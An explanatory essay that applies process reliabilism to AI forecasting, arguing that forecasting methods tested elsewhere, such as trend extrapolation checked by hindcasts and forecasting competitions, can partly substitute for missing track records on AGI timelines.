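# Validated methods as a substitute for outcome track records in AI forecasting

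## Why AI forecasts lack a track record, and what reliabilism offers instead

AI forecasting is the practice of putting dates or probabilities on future developments in artificial intelligence. It mainly concerns human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly a system that can do people's intellectual work about as well as they can. It also covers the chance that such systems cause a catastrophe, possibly as severe as human extinction. Forecasts on both differ widely. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, though in December 2025 he was still saying five to ten years. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), reports that an expert panel polled by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026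 gave a median date of 2050.

Readers can compare weather or election forecasters by how often they have been right. They can't do this for forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, because nobody has a track record on that question. Process reliabilism, a theory from the philosophy of knowledge, holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. On this view, readers could judge an AI forecast by the method behind it, and a method that has done well on other subjects might deserve some trust on AI.

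### Scoring forecasts

A track record is a forecaster's scored results on resolved questions, those whose outcomes are known. For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines it as (f − o)², where f is the stated probability, from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

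Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of five events, and four of them happen. Her squared error is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for each of those four and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 for the fifth, for a total of 0.80 and an average of 0.16. A colleague who gave each event a 100% chance would average 0.20, because his single miss would have a squared error of 1.

The first forecaster is also well calibrated, since the events she gave an 80% chance happened 80% of the time. But calibration is only part of skill. Someone who knows that it rains on three days in ten and says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. His Brier score is 0.21. To do better, he would have to give higher probabilities on the days when it rains.

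The formula squares the error so that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is p and reports f, her expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest when f equals p. With the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the expected penalty would be p + f(1 − 2p), and someone who believed 70% would do best to report 100%. For scale, Kučinskas and colleagues give a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.086 on the ForecastBench benchmark for superforecasters, people with outstanding results in earlier geopolitical tournaments.

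### Why the AI questions stay unscored

A forecast can be scored only if outsiders can tell whether the predicted event has happened, and with AGI they often can't. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its 2026 list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but, as Lee observes, doesn't define the term. The report does grade itself, and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among its ten predictions from the year before. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did use a definition, which requires a system to beat top-decile experts at non-physical work for no more than five times what a person costs.

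The problem became concrete in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an AGI era, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold. ARC Prize, the foundation behind a test on which the model had just set a record, wrote on the day of the release that it was not claiming the model was AGI. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) separates three meanings of the word: a machine that does well-specified tasks under supervision, one that people can leave to work alone, and one that surpasses everyone. A forecast of "AGI by 2026" was right in the supervised sense and wrong in the other two.

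Careful wording helps less than one might hope. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' median date for when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, but their median date for when every occupation would be fully automatable was 2116, 69 years later. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* notes that this is odd, because an occupation is itself a large task, so the automation of all occupations should come no later than the automation of all tasks.

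A forecast for 2050 also can't be scored until 2050, long after the decisions that depended on it have been made. It isn't clear that results on shorter-term questions can substitute. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on long-range forecasters and no way to tell whether short-range skill extends to long-range forecasting.

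Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to judge by track record. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor begin with the disagreement in a long tournament in late 2022, in which participants tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median forecasting expert gave 0.38%. They argue that past scores can't settle the disagreement because nothing in the record resembles the event. If a brilliant election forecaster announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, the forecaster's election record would not convince anyone. The example is persuasive partly because aliens are such an extreme case. How far forecasting skill transfers between more closely related subjects is an empirical question, and the case for tested methods depends on the answer.

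A good record on everyday questions is almost no evidence of how well a forecaster handles very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows it too but never forecasts below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two answered separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a trillion questions for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. If both answered the same questions, neither could benefit from an easier set, and the same arithmetic gives a number in the tens of thousands.

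### Ninety-five old predictions

Some forecasts of human-level AI have nevertheless passed their predicted dates. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the year to which the predictor gave 50% odds or, if the predictor gave a range, its midpoint. The paper compares expert predictions with non-expert predictions, and both with the fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI.

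Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions of when AI would arrive often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The fifteen predictions that had failed, most of them made before the slump in AI research of the 1980s and 1990s, followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise seemed to add nothing. They also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, but the data did not support it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

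That conclusion came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced the "expert" label to a column that recorded how a prediction had been argued, not who had made it, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, among others, appeared in both groups. The groups do differ when the data are sorted by occupation. In AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the median for predictions made since 2000 is 2033 among researchers working specifically on AGI, 2051 among other AI researchers, and 2101 among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. This could be because AGI researchers know more or because optimists choose to become AGI researchers, and the data don't show which.

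Some of the clustering remains in Armstrong's recount on the corrected groups. He found that 36% of all predictions lay 10 to 25 years ahead, with 54% among AGI researchers and 27% among other AI researchers, though he called the data incredibly sparse. The fifteen failures are weak evidence about anyone's skill, because only predictions that named an early date could have failed by 2012. The sample therefore left out predictions of later dates such as 2050, however accurate they turn out to be.

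The paper's account of when experts perform well has aged better. Drawing on psychological research, Armstrong and Sotala list conditions that help: tasks that repeat, problems that split into parts and, above all, quick feedback. Predicting when a machine that has never existed will be built offers almost none of these. They suggest that forecasters can improve their chances of being right by breaking the problem down as far as possible and training on related tasks that do provide feedback. This practical advice on forming beliefs that nobody can check is close to reliabilism, a theory philosophers developed for other reasons.

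### Goldman's theory of justified belief

In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Goldman wanted to explain why some beliefs are justified and others are not, without using notions such as "good grounds" that already presuppose the answer. Earlier proposals had considered features such as whether the believer could doubt the belief or whether holding it guaranteed its truth. Goldman objected that they ignored what caused the belief. For example, someone may come to believe a difficult mathematical truth through utterly confused reasoning. That belief cannot be false, but nobody would call it justified.

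Goldman proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that causes it, meaning the process's tendency to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning and hasty generalisation produce false beliefs much of the time, while perception, memory, introspection and good reasoning mostly produce true ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) uses the term "truth ratio" for the share of a process's output that is true. The required ratio is vague, as is the ordinary idea of justification, but it must be well above one half and need not reach 1, so a justified belief can be false. Justification also comes in degrees. A person who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than one who glimpses it far off.

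Two employees both believe that their firm will survive the year, one because she has studied its accounts and order book, the other because she cannot bear the thought of losing her job. The firm survives, so both get the same score on this question. Over many firms and many years, however, predictions based on the accounts would be right fairly often, while predictions based on hope would be right only by luck.

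Reasoning raises a complication, because even excellent reasoning yields falsehoods when it starts from false premises. Goldman accordingly distinguishes belief-independent processes, which take no beliefs as input (perception is the standard case), from belief-dependent ones, such as inference and memory, which work on beliefs the person already has. A belief-dependent process needs only conditional reliability: enough of its conclusions are true when its inputs are true. His two principles follow:

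- A belief that comes directly from a reliable belief-independent process is justified.
- A belief that comes directly from a belief-dependent process is justified if that process is at least conditionally reliable and the beliefs it started from are themselves justified.

An accountant's flawless arithmetic on invented receipts fails the second principle. The arithmetic is conditionally reliable, but the inputs have no standing.

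Goldman acknowledged in a note that his principles can count a belief as justified even when it comes from a very unreliable chain of fairly reliable steps. If each of ten successive inferences has a 90% chance of being sound, all ten are sound only about 35% of the time. He explained that he was describing the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without noticing this problem, and that a stricter theory could tighten the principles. Anyone using many steps of reasoning to forecast when AGI will arrive would want the stricter theory.

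He also left open how broadly to describe a process. Only a type of process has a truth ratio, and a type so narrow that it occurs once is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Beddor (2026) counts this "generality problem" among the main challenges to reliabilism. He is cautiously optimistic about the view, provided that it adopts some of what its rivals say about evidence. Forecasters face the same problem when deciding whether a procedure's record belongs to "extending trends" or to something much more specific.

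Two further features of Goldman's reliabilism matter for forecasts. First, believers need not know or be able to show that their process is reliable. The public does need some indication of reliability to decide whom to believe, and a later variant, approved-list reliabilism, concerns the processes that onlookers already regard as reliable. Second, a belief from a reliable process can still be unjustified if the person ignores evidence against it. In Goldman's example, Jones's parents, whom he has every reason to trust, falsely tell him that his memories of being seven are inventions. His memory is sound, but if he keeps trusting it despite their testimony, his beliefs are not justified.

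### From beliefs to forecasting methods

Forecasting procedures are methods rather than processes in Goldman's strict sense. *Reply to Goldman* (Berker, 2015) recounts that Goldman's later work reserves "process" for the mind's built-in operations and calls learnable procedures, such as statistical analyses, "methods". For methods, on this account, it also matters whether the person acquired them in a suitable way. People can state, teach and test a method apart from whoever uses it. A forecast of 70% is neither true nor false, so a truth ratio does not apply to it directly, and calibration and the Brier score are needed instead.

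Arguments about AI often use three methods. Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by continuing its past rate of change. Reference-class reasoning finds a set of similar past cases and starts from how often, or how fast, the thing happened in them. Decomposition splits a question into parts, estimates each and combines the estimates. All three are belief-dependent, since someone must first choose the trend, the cases or the parts, so a good record can establish at most their conditional reliability. But they do have records on subjects where the outcomes are known. Can a method validated on those subjects substitute for the track record that forecasters of advanced AI lack?

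## The argument from tested methods to credible forecasts

Suppose a forecaster predicts that by 2029 AI systems will be able to finish, unaided, a piece of work that takes a software engineer a month. She got the date by extending a measured trend, and nobody has ever scored a forecast of hers about AI. The argument for believing her anyway has five premises:

1. The reliability of the method that produced a forecast is what justifies the forecast.
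2. The method has proved reliable in the domains where people have tested it.
3. That reliability transfers to AI.
4. The forecaster really applied the method.
5. The inputs she gave the method are themselves justified.

If all five hold, her forecast deserves about as much trust as the method's other results, even though she has no track record on AI. If any fails, the method's good record gives little reason to believe this forecast.

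Premise 1 is a philosophical claim, which researchers can test by looking for cases of reliability without justification, or the reverse. The other four need evidence. For premise 2, researchers can try a method on questions with known answers, sometimes by hindcasting, which means forecasting past events from the data available before them. They have done this for trend extrapolation, reference-class reasoning and decomposition. Premise 3 depends on whether accuracy in one domain predicts accuracy in another, and on how accurate forecasts have been on AI questions that have already resolved. Evidence on premise 4 comes from attempts to grade forecasts by procedure, which show how well outsiders can tell what a forecaster did. Readers have to check premise 5 for each forecast, because it concerns the data behind that forecast.

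### Learned methods

Premises 1 and 5 together resemble Goldman's 1979 principle for reasoning, which requires a conditionally reliable process and justified inputs. But that principle concerned mental processes, and trend extrapolation is a learned method. Goldman addressed learned methods and their relation to native processes in *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986). Rabinowitz (2005) explains in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief* that a belief reached by a learned method is fully justified only if the person's native processes are reliable, the method is reliable, and the person acquired the method through a process that tends to pick out reliable methods.

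The condition about acquisition is easy to overlook. Rabinowitz imagines a student, Henry, who misses a lecture and copies the formula for the area of a circle from a friend's notes. The formula is right, but Henry would have copied a false statement, such as that electrons have a positive charge, just as readily, so the way he acquired the formula did not ensure that it was right.

Forecasters face this problem whenever they have several methods to choose from. Suppose three respectable methods date human-level AI to 2031, 2040 and 2065, and a forecaster adopts whichever one agrees with what she already thought. Even if that method has an excellent record, her way of choosing it does not, and the choice largely determined the date. Her forecast would be much more credible if she had chosen the method before seeing its answer.

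*Reliabilism*, Mattey's lecture notes on a paper Goldman published in 1988, adds another condition, that the person must have no reason to think the method unreliable. The notes also discuss a man in a pre-scientific culture who predicts the future by astrology, which everyone around him approves of. When a prediction fails, the astrologers may have an explanation that he is in no position to fault. Goldman thought that people are torn about this man because "justified" has two senses. The man is weakly justified, because he can't be blamed for his beliefs, but he isn't strongly justified, because his method doesn't work. A community of AI forecasters who share a method and explain away its misses could also be weakly justified, but people who have to act on their forecasts need strong justification.

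Hatfield (1986), in *Cognition and Epistemic Reliability*, doubted that psychologists could separate native processes from learned methods as Goldman wanted. Even recognising a chair requires the concept of a chair, which people learn. This is a serious problem for Goldman's plan to have cognitive scientists measure the reliability of native processes. It is less serious for the argument about forecasts, because everyone agrees that forecasting procedures are learned.

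### Which record belongs to the method

Premise 1 also assumes that each forecast comes from an identifiable method with a definite level of reliability. But how reliable a method is can depend on how broadly it is described, which is known as the generality problem. Mattey recounts an objection by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who imagined someone consulting tea leaves at exactly 2:17 one Friday to learn how many planets there are. If the answer happens to be right, and the method can be used only once, it has never failed. Goldman replied that the person is simply reading tea leaves, since nobody thinks of the time of day as part of the method.

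Forecasters can also make a method look reliable by defining it narrowly, and this is harder to spot in forecasting. The record of "extending trends" includes a great many failures, while the record of "extending smooth price trends that have lasted thirty years" includes fewer. With enough qualifications, a forecaster could describe a method that has succeeded every time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two proposals that would help. James Beebe suggests starting with a broad description of the procedure and dividing it until no further division makes a difference to reliability. Jack Lyons would include the conditions that affect how well a process works, such as lighting for vision. For trend extrapolation, the obvious conditions would be the length of the data series and how far ahead the forecast reaches. Critics of Beebe argue that his procedure either fails to settle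 on a single type or goes on dividing until reliability means nothing more than being right. Forecasters usually run out of data long before that point. A hundred scored forecasts divided by series length, distance ahead and subject, with two categories for each, leave about a dozen per group, too few to measure accuracy well.

Reliability can change over time, too. Matthew Frise's example, also in the encyclopedia, is that weather forecasts are more reliable now than they were twenty years ago, so it is unclear which years should count in judging a belief based on today's forecast. An average over a forecasting method's whole history could understate its current reliability, or overstate it if the world has become harder to predict.

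Premise 2 also requires that the method could have failed the test. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver, Roxanne, who has no reason to trust her fuel gauge but believes whatever it reads. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was therefore right. After doing this many times, she decides that the gauge is reliable. Her investigation could never have shown the gauge to be wrong, because she never looked in the tank. Checking a forecast of AI progress against estimates from the same trend line would have the same flaw, so the measured outcomes have to come from a source other than the method.

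Most forecasting advice also combines several practices, and the combination can have a good record even though part of it is bad. Mattey describes how Goldman dealt with the equivalent problem for systems of rules, which he called the epistemic free rider problem. A system can include a poor rule and still produce mostly true beliefs because its other rules are good. Goldman therefore required that no subset of the rules have too low a truth ratio. Applied to forecasting, this would mean testing the parts of a procedure as well as the whole, and a forecaster who borrows only one part would need to know how that part performed.

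### Norman and the approved list

The best-known objection to reliabilism is that a belief can come from a reliable process and still be unjustified. In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour described a man called Norman who is perfectly reliable as a clairvoyant but has no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or his having one. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, without any vision, that the President is in New York City. BonJour held that Norman is not justified in believing this, although he would be if reliability alone justified beliefs.

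An AI forecaster could, like Norman, have hunches about dates that happen to be very accurate, though neither he nor anyone else has any reason to think they are. Premise 1, taken literally, would count his hunches as justified, but few people would want to plan around them.

The encyclopedia surveys several reliabilist answers to BonJour. Goldman briefly suggested in 1986 that Norman's belief starts out justified but loses that status, as a belief does when someone holds evidence against it. Lyons holds that a belief formed without inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, and Norman seems to have acquired his power suddenly. Lyons's answer is of little use for judging forecasts, since forecasts come from inference.

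Goldman's approved-list account, proposed in 1992, gives a more useful answer here. It is a two-stage theory of how people decide what counts as justified. First, people observe how often various ways of forming beliefs lead to the truth, and they build mental lists of approved and disapproved ones. Then they call a belief justified if it came from a process on their approved list or from one that closely resembles it, and unjustified if it came from a disapproved one. Fricker's *Unreliable Testimony* defends a similar account of knowledge, called "approved-list reliabilism". Few people have an entry for Norman's exact power, but many have extrasensory perception on their disapproved list. They therefore judge his belief unjustified even though BonJour's story stipulates that the power is reliable.

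This describes fairly well how readers treat forecasts. Many would approve of extending a long series of prices and disapprove of reading tea leaves, no matter who read them. A validated method, one whose accuracy researchers have measured on resolved questions in at least one domain, has publicly earned a place on the list, unlike the secret hunches of a gifted individual. So Norman is less of a problem for forecasters who use validated methods than for those who ask the public to trust their intuition.

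However, the approved-list account only explains when people will call a belief justified, not when the belief is likely to be true. Reliabilists also use the account to answer another standard objection, about a world in which an evil demon feeds everyone false perceptions. Since perception is on our approved list, we judge the demon's victims justified, although we know that their perceptions are false. If advanced AI breaks with the patterns of the past, today's best forecasting methods could be like perception in the demon's world. Readers would reasonably continue to approve of these methods even though the methods gave wrong answers.

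The lists also leave the hardest judgement to the reader, who has to decide whether a new use of a method closely resembles the uses that earned it approval. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes global reliability, which is how well a method does across all or many of its applications, from local reliability, which is how well it does in situations close to the one at hand. People mostly learn about a method's global reliability, but to judge an AI forecast they need to know its local reliability. Two readers may also have different lists. On one version of the account, a claim that a forecast is justified is true if the method is on the speaker's own list, so an economist could correctly call a forecast justified while an engineer correctly called the same forecast unjustified.

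Roderick Firth objected that deciding whether a rule is reliable requires predicting its future results from its past ones, and past success may be a poor guide. Goldman replied that reliabilism involves no such prediction, an answer Rabinowitz reports and accepts. Goldman argued that people can learn from experience the conditions under which a process tends to yield truths, and infer that it will do so in "normal worlds", meaning worlds that fit our general beliefs about this one. This may be enough to defend a definition of justification, but it doesn't help someone deciding whom to believe about AI in 2040. That person does have to predict, and may suspect that advanced AI will upset some of those general beliefs.

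Premise 1 therefore needs amending. It should say that a method's reliability gives the public a reason to believe a forecast if the public has evidence of that reliability, the forecaster did not choose the method because of the answer it gives, and nobody has good reason to think the method fails in this case. Premises 2 and 3 supply most of the evidence this version requires.

### The record of a person and the record of a method

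A track record belongs to a person. Goldman, again in the encyclopedia, gives an example of how much such a record can establish by itself. Geraldine sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots, using roughly the same technique each time. A friend who cannot describe in any detail how she grips the ball or picks her angle can still conclude that she has some fairly reliable way of shooting.

Readers can trust a superforecaster because of her track record without knowing how she makes her forecasts. But then they can't teach her technique to anyone else or tell which parts of it would still work on unfamiliar questions.

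Anyone can adopt a method, and researchers can study when it fails. But the method's record is evidence about a particular forecast only if the forecaster used the method, which is why the argument needs premise 4.

Some forecasting methods require no judgment from the user. For example, a rule might calculate a quantity's average yearly growth over the last five years and assume the same growth for another year. If the quantity has risen from 100 to 161, the average growth is 10% a year, and the forecast for next year is 177. Anyone who applies the rule correctly to the same figures will get the same answer. Once researchers have measured the rule's accuracy, the user's own track record shows only whether they do the arithmetic carefully.

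Bishop and Trout (2005), in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, discuss statistical prediction rules, simple formal rules that have matched human experts on a wide variety of problems and have typically beaten them. Where such a rule exists, an expert's reputation is a weak reason to prefer her judgement. Bishop and Trout base their theory of good reasoning on this kind of success, which they require to be robust across different settings.

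Most AI forecasts involve judgement that the stated method doesn't cover. In reference-class reasoning, the forecaster has to decide which past cases are similar. Human-level AI could be compared to electricity, nuclear weapons, or the appearance of a new intelligent species, so two people can follow the method faithfully and reach very different answers. Similarly, decomposition requires the forecaster to choose the parts.

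The spread of scores among people using the same method is one measure of how much the unstated judgement matters. Suppose a hundred people use a method on the same questions and average a Brier score of 0.16. If all their scores fall between 0.155 and 0.165, it hardly matters who used the method. If the scores run from 0.08 to 0.24, some users did about as well as superforecasters and others barely beat answering 50% every time. Knowing the method then gives a reader a reasonable first estimate of a forecaster's accuracy, but the forecaster's own record still adds a lot. A study that tested the method only on talented volunteers would mislead readers further, because some of the accuracy it attributed to the method would come from the volunteers' talent.

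Forecasters also adjust the dates their methods produce. Suppose a trend points to 2031, but the forecaster finds that implausibly early and publishes 2036. She may be right, but the method's record supports 2031, and the five years she added come from judgement that nobody has scored. Her readers can't easily guard against this, since they see only the published date. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has argued that when people accept a claim on someone's word, their justification depends partly on how reliably that person formed the belief. If he's right, an unreliable step in making a forecast weakens readers' justification for believing it, even if the forecaster left that step out of her account.

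### A sound rule and a faulty series

Even a mechanical rule, applied exactly, can mislead if the data are wrong. In the example of the forecaster who predicted month-long tasks by 2029, suppose that AI systems could really handle tasks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours in four successive years, so the length doubled every year. If the doubling continued, they would reach a working month, roughly 167 hours, about 4.4 years after the last measurement.

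Suppose that halfway through the series the testers switched to an easier set of tasks, which doubled every later reading without anyone noticing. The forecaster sees 1, 2, 8 and 16 hours. Her rule uses the average growth from the first reading to the last, which is now a factor of about 2.5 a year. Starting from 16 hours, she forecasts 167 hours in about 2.5 years, nearly two years too soon.

The errors grow the further ahead she looks. Three years out, the rule gives 256 hours when the right figure is 64, so it is four times too high. A factor of two comes from the false starting point, and another factor of two comes from the false growth rate. Six years out, the forecast is eight times too high.

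The forecast fails because of premise 5, not because of the rule. The rule is still conditionally reliable, since it would have given the right answer from the right figures, and its record elsewhere is unchanged. If the testers had been careful and had a good record themselves, the forecaster might even have been justified in trusting their figures. Her forecast would then have been justified but badly wrong, which reliabilism allows. If she had ignored a published warning about the new tasks, her forecast would not have been justified.

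Hatfield made a broader point about inputs that also applies here. Goldman discussed the mental habit of searching memory for information that fits a new belief. Hatfield argued that nobody can assign this habit a reliability of its own, because whether it spreads truth or error depends on whether the person's existing beliefs are mostly true or mostly false.

A forecasting rule's measured accuracy depends on the quality of its inputs. A test of trend extrapolation on decades of well-kept price records shows how well the rule works with records of that quality. If measurements of AI progress are noisier, or if the way progress is measured keeps changing, the same rule will do worse on AI even if AI progress is as regular as the prices were. Doubts about premise 5 can therefore lead to doubts about premise 3. But readers can at least investigate who collected the figures and whether the way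 of measuring changed, years before anyone knows whether the forecast was right.

### Whether only a record on AI counts

Some people who think hard about AI risk reject premise 3. They hold that forecasters earn deference through a visible record in the domain in question, because people often have good judgement in their own field and wild opinions outside it. Superforecasters' results on geopolitics, they argue, are therefore almost no reason to adopt superforecasters' views on AI. They add that superforecasters have badly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, which counts against deferring to them on AI.

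The critics accept some substitutes for a track record. They would defer to mathematicians about mathematics, for example, because mathematicians can check one another's work and the profession selects heavily for being right. They would also defer to someone whose arguments repeatedly turned out to be sound when the critics checked them. But they think superforecasters have not been selected as strictly, and that many superforecasters know little about AI.

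One reply is that a strict same-domain rule would disqualify everyone. The effect of AI on the world depends on technical progress, how quickly firms adopt AI and what governments do, and nobody has a scored record on all of these together. Whether skill at predicting benchmark scores carries over to estimating the chance of a catastrophe is perhaps no easier to settle than whether geopolitical forecasting skill does.

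The critics' observation about wild opinions is also about people. A physicist may hold silly views on history because she reasons differently when she leaves her field. A mechanical rule can't become overconfident or stop checking its sources. It can still fail on AI if AI progress behaves differently from the things researchers tested the rule on, but evidence could confirm or allay that specific worry. The critics' reason for distrusting people outside their field therefore applies only weakly to mechanical methods, and more strongly to methods that leave a lot to judgement.

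Some critics say their real dispute with superforecasters is over the choice of base rate. They think advanced AI is more like a new and smarter species than an ordinary new technology, which very rarely causes extinction. This objection is to the input of reference-class reasoning, not to the method, so it belongs under premise 5.

The strongest reply is that evidence from other domains should count, but less than evidence from AI. Suppose a method beat a simple baseline in 80 of 100 tests on other subjects but in only 2 of 8 tests on AI. Counting all the tests equally gives a success rate of 82 out of 108, or 76%. Counting only the AI tests gives 25%. If each outside test counts for a tenth of an AI test, the outside record is worth 8 successes in 10, and the total is 10 in 18, or 56%. The disagreement is over how much weight to give outside tests, and the only way to settle it is to see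 how often success in one domain has gone with success in another.

With no AI tests, any exchange rate above zero leaves the estimate at 80%. At an exchange rate of a tenth, however, the estimate rests on the equivalent of only ten tests, so a few results on AI could change it considerably. A reader who expects AI to be harder to forecast than the other subjects should start below 80%. An exchange rate of zero gives no estimate for either the tested method or the critics' own method.

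## Trend extrapolation

The forecaster who expects AI to finish a month of engineering work by 2029 used trend extrapolation. Researchers can test this method with little effort, because a computer can apply one rule to thousands of past time series.

### From a series to a forecast

The forecaster first chooses a series, a quantity measured the same way at many points in time. She then chooses a functional form, such as a straight line, which adds the same amount each year, or an exponential curve, which multiplies by the same factor each year. Next she picks a fitting window, the stretch of past data she uses to estimate the rate. Finally, she extends the curve and puts error bars around it.

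Suppose a component cost $1,000 ten years ago, $500 five years ago and $125 today. A straight line through the first and last prices reaches zero in about seventeen months, which is absurd, so a forecaster fits an exponential curve instead. The price halved three times over the whole ten years but twice in the last five, so it will be about $16 in another ten years at the first rate and about $8 at the second. The forecaster can't choose between the two periods by arithmetic alone.

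A forecaster's error bars could mislead her. If she calculates them only from the scatter of past prices around the trend curve, she is assuming that the curve will keep its shape and rate. Tests on past data show how far forecasts stray when the shape or rate sometimes changes.

### Forecasting competitions and Tetlock's experts

Since the early 1980s, the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised competitions in which entrants see the early part of many time series and forecast the rest. The first competition used 1,001 series, the third (M3) used 3,003 and the fourth (M4) used 100,000, mostly from business and economics.

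Exponential smoothing, a simple rule that forecasts from a weighted average of past values, with recent values weighted most, has done well in forecasting competitions. A textbook chapter, *Exponential smoothing*, traces the rule's reputation to M3, which compared more than 20 methods, and adds that it still outperformed 92.5% of the submissions in M5. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that none of six pure machine-learning methods in M4 beat a benchmark that combined simple rules, and only one beat a seasonally adjusted "no change" forecast. The two most accurate entries in M4 also got their 95% intervals right, so forecasters can sometimes state their own uncertainty well. A 1991 paper by Makridakis and Hibon, also titled *Exponential smoothing*, tried different starting values and error measures when fitting the rule to the 1,001 series of the first competition and found, contrary to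 expectations, that these choices had no effect on accuracy.

The competitions also support damping, which means reducing a trend's growth the further ahead it is forecast. If a series has been growing by 10 units a year, an undamped forecast adds 100 over ten years. A damped forecast that multiplies the growth by 0.9 each year adds 9 in the first year, 8.1 in the second and about 59 over ten years, and it can never add more than 90 in total. Newer methods have had difficulty beating damped trends. But when researchers fitted the damped method to the M3 series, the best fit was a truly damped trend for only about 43% of them. For the rest it was a special case of the method, ranging from no growth to undamped growth. The method's success may owe as much to this flexibility as to damping itself.

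The yearly forecasts in the M3 and M4 competitions extended at most six years ahead, so the results are good evidence of how well extrapolation predicts next year's sales, but weak evidence for AI in 2040.

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who professionally advised or commented on political and economic affairs. Many questions offered three outcomes: more of something, less of it, or about the same. Tetlock compared the experts' accuracy with that of simple rules, including some that predicted the recent trend would continue. As a group, the experts did not beat these extrapolation rules, and more elaborate statistical models beat both. Extrapolation is therefore a strong baseline, although Tetlock's experts were only slightly better than chance, so a rule could match them without being very accurate. In a later tournament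 that included AI questions, extrapolation again matched or beat human forecasters.

### Hindcasts of technology costs

Forecasters of AI need to know how well trends hold for technologies, over periods longer than six years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of products ranging from transistors and solar panels to Japanese beer. They assumed that the logarithm of cost, y, follows a random walk with drift:

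y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and n is a random shock with standard deviation s. Shocks are permanent in this model. If a shortage raises the price, the next forecast starts from the higher price, whereas a forecast from a line fitted through all the data would return to the line.

To forecast t years ahead, Farmer and Lafond took the latest value and added t times the average of the last m yearly changes. Such a forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, and t independent shocks have a combined variance of s²t. The forecaster may also have the drift wrong. An average of m changes has a variance of s²/m, and multiplying the drift by t multiplies its variance by t², so this adds s²t²/m. Together:

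variance of the forecast error ≈ s²(t + t²/m)

A ten-year forecast based on six yearly changes has a typical error of √(10 + 100/6) × s, or about 5.2s, where s is the standard deviation of the yearly changes. With thirty yearly changes, the typical error is about 3.7s. Five times as much data cuts the error by less than a third because more data doesn't reduce the error from future shocks.

These figures are too low for two reasons. The forecaster has to estimate s from the same m changes, which multiplies the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3) and raises the typical errors to 6.7s and 3.8s. Shocks also tend to be correlated, with one bad year following another. Farmer and Lafond found squared errors about twice as large as the simple formula implies, and accounted for the difference by allowing for this correlation. Their approximate formula for correlated shocks gives typical errors of about 8.7s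 and 5.1s.

For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimated that costs fell by about 10% a year and that s was 0.15. At that rate, the price after ten years should be 37% of today's. With thirty years of data, the range within one typical error of that forecast is 17% to 79% of today's price. With six years of data, it is 10% to 136%, so the forecaster couldn't confidently rule out a rise. Farmer and Lafond's own forecast used 33 yearly changes up to 2013 and gave a probability of roughly 5% that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

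Their evidence comes from hindcasts. At each point in a technology's history, they fitted the drift to the last five yearly changes and forecast every later year with data, up to twenty years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts. Forecasts became more accurate with longer fitting windows, up to the sixteen yearly changes they tested in detail. Beyond eleven years, there was some sign that progress was slower than forecast, but few series were long enough to check.

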